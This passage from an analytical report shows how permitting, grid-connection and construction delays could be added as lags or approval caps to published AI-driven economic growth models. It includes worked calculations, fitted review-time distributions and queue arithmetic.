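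## Turning the durations into parameters for growth models

A delay like the gas plant's can be a small correction in one takeoff model and the main limit on growth in another, depending on how fast each model's economy would otherwise grow.

### How three published models treat delay

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research institute Epoch AI, puts a price on speed. A planner who expands the capital stock slowly pays close to the normal price, while one who expands it quickly pays a surcharge that grows with the square of the investment. An "adjustment timescale", one year by default, sets the size of the surcharge. At that setting, a planner who invests at a yearly rate equal to the whole existing stock turns 73% of the money into capital and loses 27%. (The paper's parameter table gives the loss as around 70%, which doesn't match its equation.)

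For computing hardware the surcharge is steeper and the default timescale is two years. Epoch AI based the two years on VerWey's averages for chip factories, which leave out the permits and design that come before construction. Exyte's estimate of 38 months for a US factory includes both, and it falls within the range of one to four years that *GATE* allows. If the planner adds chips fast enough to double the stock in a year, ignoring wear, then by the model's formula the chips cost 5.7 times the normal price with a two-year timescale and about 12 times with 38 months.

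The surcharge doesn't delay new capital, which starts work as soon as the planner pays for it. That is a fair way to model overtime or bidding for scarce equipment, but a poor way to model a lawsuit, which a developer can't shorten by spending more. Epoch AI names electricity supply as a constraint to add in later versions. The regulations it mentions would keep AI out of certain occupations rather than delay construction.

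Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robots could build more robots, also has no lag. It uses two methods to estimate that robots and factories could at first double in about a year. The first compares US manufacturers' $5.4 trillion of capital with the $2.6 trillion of value they produce in a year (the note mistakenly gives both figures in billions). At that rate, capital could reproduce itself in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one. The second starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Forethought raises this to between one and two years, mainly because new factories take that long to build and faster construction costs more. It then lowers the estimate again because AI would replace paid planners and managers.

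Neither method allows any time for permits, grid connections or lawsuits. Forethought also summarises an interview with the researcher Damon Binder, who used tables of what each industry buys from the others. Binder also estimated a doubling roughly every year, "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation".

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) model a delay directly in an appendix to *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Savings turn into capital gradually, with an average delay of 1/η years, where η is the speed of adjustment. If capital would grow by 30% a year without the delay, an average delay of 3.3 years cuts growth to 62% of that rate. They think the true delay is probably a few years, and they conclude that modelers can safely ignore it because other parameters are much more uncertain.

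| Model | How delay enters | Default | Measured duration that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE*, ordinary capital | Extra cost of fast investment | 1 year | None directly |
| *GATE*, computing hardware | Steeper extra cost | 2 years | 38 months for a US chip factory, with permits and design |
| Forethought | Extra cost of building factories fast | 1 to 2 years to build a factory | None, so a modeler has to add a lag |
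| Erdil and Besiroglu | Gradual delay, 1/η | A few years | Investment decision to operation |

The three calculations below are new and deliberately simple, and none of these publications contains them.

### A distribution for environmental reviews

A simulation that gives each project its own review time needs a whole distribution, not just a median. The lognormal distribution is a natural choice because it has no negative values and a long right tail. The logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve, whose width is the spread, σ. Two published figures are enough to fit it. The median sets the centre, and the ratio of the mean to the median sets the spread:

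σ = √(2 × ln(mean ÷ median))

For 2021–2024, the Council on Environmental Quality reports a median of 2.5 years and a mean of 3.8 years from notice of intent to record of decision. If review times follow a lognormal distribution, these figures imply that the standard deviation of their natural logarithms is about 0.92. A modeler can then simulate one review by drawing z from a standard normal distribution and calculating 2.5 × exp(0.92z). In this model, one review in ten takes more than about eight years.

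The fit can be tested on the older data, because the Council on Environmental Quality published the quartiles and a full chart of durations for 2010–2018. The median of 3.5 years and the mean of 4.5 years give a spread of 0.71. The next table compares the fitted curve with the Council's figures.

| Reviews finished in 2010–2018 | Fitted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Share that took up to 1 year | 3.9% | 2.7% |
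| Lower quartile | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Upper quartile | 5.6 years | 6.0 years |
| 90th percentile | 8.7 years | About 8.9 years |
| Share that took over 10 years | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| Share that took over 16 years | 1.6% | 0.5% |

The fit is good up to about ten years but produces three times as many reviews of more than 16 years as the sample contains. A simulation could reject any draw above 25 years, the length of the longest review in the sample.

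The fit for 2021–2024 is harder to check. It implies that 40% of reviews reached a decision within two years, but the Council found that only 39% had reached the final EIS by then, and the final EIS comes before the decision. The fit therefore overstates the share of quick reviews. Both fits also leave out reviews that are still open, so their durations are probably somewhat too short.

The spread in durations matters most when a project depends on several reviews at once. Suppose a factory can't open until a mine, a power line and the factory itself each have a record of decision. If the three reviews start together and their durations are independent, the median wait for all three is 5.3 years, but the median for each one is 2.5. The chance that all three finish within 2.5 years is one in eight. If the durations were correlated, for example because a lack of biologists slowed all three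 reviews, they would tend to finish at similar times and the median wait for all three would be shorter.

### A lag between investment and growth

In the simplest model of self-reproducing capital, the existing capital K builds new capital at a constant rate a, so K′(t) = aK(t). Now suppose that each new factory opens τ years after the decision to build it. What opens today then depends on how much capital existed τ years ago:

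K′(t) = aK(t − τ)

If capital settles into steady growth at a rate g, the capital of τ years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of exp(−gτ). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

g = a × exp(−gτ)

A spreadsheet can solve this by trial and error. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years.

| Doubling time without a lag | 1-year lag | 3-year lag | 5-year lag | 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
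| 2 years | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 1 year | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 year | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 week | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

With the three-year lag in the second row, the economy had only 42% of today's capital three years ago, so it grows at 42% of the rate it would have without the lag. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, capital three years ago was 91% of today's. The same delay therefore has little effect on growth in normal times, and past growth statistics can't show how much it would matter in a boom.

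The lag also reduces the benefit of better robots. With a three-year lag, capital that could otherwise double in 0.1 year instead of one makes the economy grow only 2.6 times as fast. Forethought expects robots eventually to double in days or weeks. If every new factory had to wait three years, capital that could otherwise double in a week would take seven months to double.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as 30% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. If capital would double in one year without a lag, a fixed lag of more than 3.7 years keeps growth below that threshold. In their gradual version, the average delay would have to exceed 6.3 years, because part of each investment becomes capital almost immediately. This describes power plants poorly, since a plant produces nothing until it has its permits and grid connection. Even in the gradual version, an average delay of five years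 would cut growth to 41% of its undelayed rate. Their advice to ignore delays is reasonable for a lag of a year, but not for the waits common at large US power plants.

By the same arithmetic, Binder's annual doubling under heavy regulation would require capital to reproduce itself in six and a half weeks if every factory faced a three-year lag. The claim is much easier to accept if regulation mostly raises costs and adds little delay.

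The first doubling is slower than the later ones. If no projects are under way when the boom starts, nothing new opens for the first three years, and capital that would double in one year without a lag takes 4.4 years to double. Projects already under way would shorten that first doubling.

The lag should follow the critical path and exclude any time already in the undelayed estimate. Forethought's first method compares the value of capital with its output and hardly allows for construction time, so its lag should run from the investment decision to the start of operation. The second method already includes one to two years of factory construction, so its lag should include only the further delay that permits, grid connections and lawsuits add before opening.

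Lags vary between projects, but if a model uses a single fixed lag, the median can be a better choice than the mean. Suppose the review is the only delay and its duration follows the fitted curve for 2021–2024. Capital that would double in one year without a lag then takes 2.2 years to double. A fixed lag equal to the median of 2.5 years also gives 2.2 years, while one equal to the mean of 3.8 years gives 2.7. The mean gives too long a doubling time because factories that open early start building others, so they add more to growth than late ones take away.

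This holds only if one factory can replace another. If production needs a mine, a power line and a factory, it can't start until the slowest of the three is finished. A fixed lag of 5.3 years, the median wait for all three reviews, gives a doubling time of 3.2 years.

The strongest reason to expect less slowing than the equation predicts is that developers can apply early. An application costs much less than a factory, so a developer who expects a boom can apply for permits years before having the money to build. If permits took three years and developers correctly foresaw capital doubling every year, they could apply today for eight times as many factories as they are building, and the approvals would arrive when they had the money to build them. Permits would then cause no lag after the first few years, though construction and equipment deliveries still would.

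US developers already do something similar. At the end of 2025 they held signed grid connection agreements for roughly 488 GW, many times the capacity they opened that year. But applying early only helps if agencies can process the applications, and a large surge could overwhelm reviewers.

### Queues and caps on approvals

Little's law connects the number of projects in a queue with how long they stay there:

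number waiting = arrival rate × average wait

By Little's law, the average number of reviews open at once equals the number finished per year times the average years each takes. This holds for any queue that is stable over a long period, whatever order the office works in. Agencies finished 1,276 environmental impact statements from 2010 to 2018, or about 142 a year, and each took 4.5 years on average, which implies that roughly 640 were open at a time. This is only an approximation because the queue was not stable. The Council on Environmental Quality's chart groups the finished statements by the year the final version was published, and the count fell from 191 for 2010 to 91 for 2018.

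The law gives the average time in a queue only if the exit rate includes every project that leaves. At the end of 2025, power plants with a total capacity of 2,061 GW were waiting for grid connections. At least 50 GW opened that year and developers withdrew another 733 GW, so about 783 GW left the queue and the average stay was about 2.6 years. Counting only the plants that opened would give 41 years. The 2.6-year average combines completed and withdrawn projects, and the plants that opened in 2025 had typically waited more than five years, so a model of the queue needs separate rates for the two groups.

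Developers who withdraw during the studies have usually spent little compared with the cost of a plant, so the high withdrawal rate does not mean that most investment in power plants is lost. Withdrawals belong in the part of the model that sets the length of the queue. Applying the 13% completion rate to the money invested in construction would greatly understate growth.

Capital still grows exponentially under a fixed approval lag, though more slowly, whereas a fixed cap on approvals lets the economy add only the same amount each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. The table compares the two for capital that would double in one year without either limit. It assumes a three-year lag, with growth already steady, and a cap that allows new capital worth half the starting stock each year.

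| Capital, as a multiple of the starting stock | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | About 1 million |
| Three-year lag | 1.8 | 4.3 | 18 | 330 |
| Fixed cap | 2 | 3.5 | 6 | 11 |

The cap looks slightly less harmful at first, when a doubling takes two years, but the next doubling takes four years and the one after that takes eight. Modelers could treat a cap as a lag without a large error only if their model covers just the first few years of a boom.

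A cap also makes the wait grow, as with the utility's backlog in the Nevada example, and the wait grows faster in a boom. If an agency can approve 100 projects a year, and applications start at 100 and double every year, it has an 11-year backlog after four years. A model that uses the first year's wait as a constant lag would leave out almost all of this delay.

One can tell a lag from a cap in real data by looking at what happens when applications rise. After the reforms, German authorities approved far more wind capacity without a longer wait, so they had not reached a firm cap. ERCOT's process of studying large electricity users in Texas one by one reached its limit when requests surged.

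A takeoff model can include both limits by setting each year's new capital to the smaller of aK(t − τ) and the cap. If agencies raise the amount they approve by 20% a year, through hiring or AI tools, the cap rises too, and capital will eventually grow by 20% a year, however productive the robots are. If an office can review 100 projects a year, the cap can be counted in projects, since the office will approve twice as much capacity if the average project doubles in size. If a particular specialist is scarce, the cap is better measured in working hours.

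### Emergencies, other countries and larger volumes

Even within one country, these parameters change quickly. A curve fitted to reviews from 2010–2018 would have overestimated the median for 2021–2024 by 40%. The December 2026 permitting act will probably make such errors larger, and a model of an AI boom has to extrapolate much further.

**A wartime push.** A government that saw AI or robots as decisive for its security would not accept typical permit review times. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the economic and military gains from AI would give governments strong reasons to lift restrictions on it. They compare such restrictions with England's failed attempt to stop exports of its industrial machinery between the 1780s and 1840s. Building permits would come under similar pressure, though a government can waive its own permits more easily than it can control a technology abroad.

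For this scenario, the minimum durations are a better starting point than the medians. If every factory in the model opened in ten months, like the first gas terminal at Wilhelmshaven, the doubling time of capital would rise from one year without a lag to about a year and a half. Forethought cites Tesla's factory in Shanghai as proof that builders can finish an ambitious plant in under a year when they really try.

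But a government can't give every project priority, and an emergency law can't supply gas turbines that haven't been built. A wartime scenario should therefore shorten reviews and lawsuits sharply, leave equipment delivery times unchanged unless new factories open, and cap the number of projects that can move at top speed.

**Other countries.** The United States has some of the best data on permits, but its durations are not a world average. Exyte gives lags for chip factories of 38 months in the United States and 19 months in Taiwan. Suppose these lags applied to all capital in two regions, and each region could double its capital in one year without a lag. Over ten years of steady growth, the region with the shorter lag would multiply its capital by about 45, and the other by about 17.

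Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian governments would have an advantage in an industrial build-up. China's fast construction of power lines fits that idea, but Taiwan, a democracy, also built its chip factories quickly. A global model should give each region its own lag and let investment move between regions. If companies can build wherever approval is fastest, the US median delay will have little effect on global growth, though it could still determine how much of the new industry is in the United States.

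**Many more projects.** The US durations come from an economy that grew by about 2.5% a year. The fastest precedents Erdil and Besiroglu cite are from China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and had a single burst of about 15%. At the growth rate the table above gives for a three-year lag, capital would grow 18-fold in a decade. If environmental impact statements increased in proportion, from the 123 published in 2024, agencies would then finish about 2,200 a year. At today's mean of 3.8 years per statement, they would have about 8,500 open at once, compared with fewer than 500 now.

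No US data show how long a review takes at that volume. The easiest sites would run out, and thousands of projects would compete for the same specialists, transmission routes and court dates. But many projects would be copies of earlier ones, which could shorten their reviews. The second Hermes reactor's permit took ten months less than the first.

A more exact median can't settle this, so it is better to run the model twice, once with a constant lag and enough reviewers for every application, and once with a cap near today's volume. In the table above, the two results differ by a factor of 30 after 20 years.
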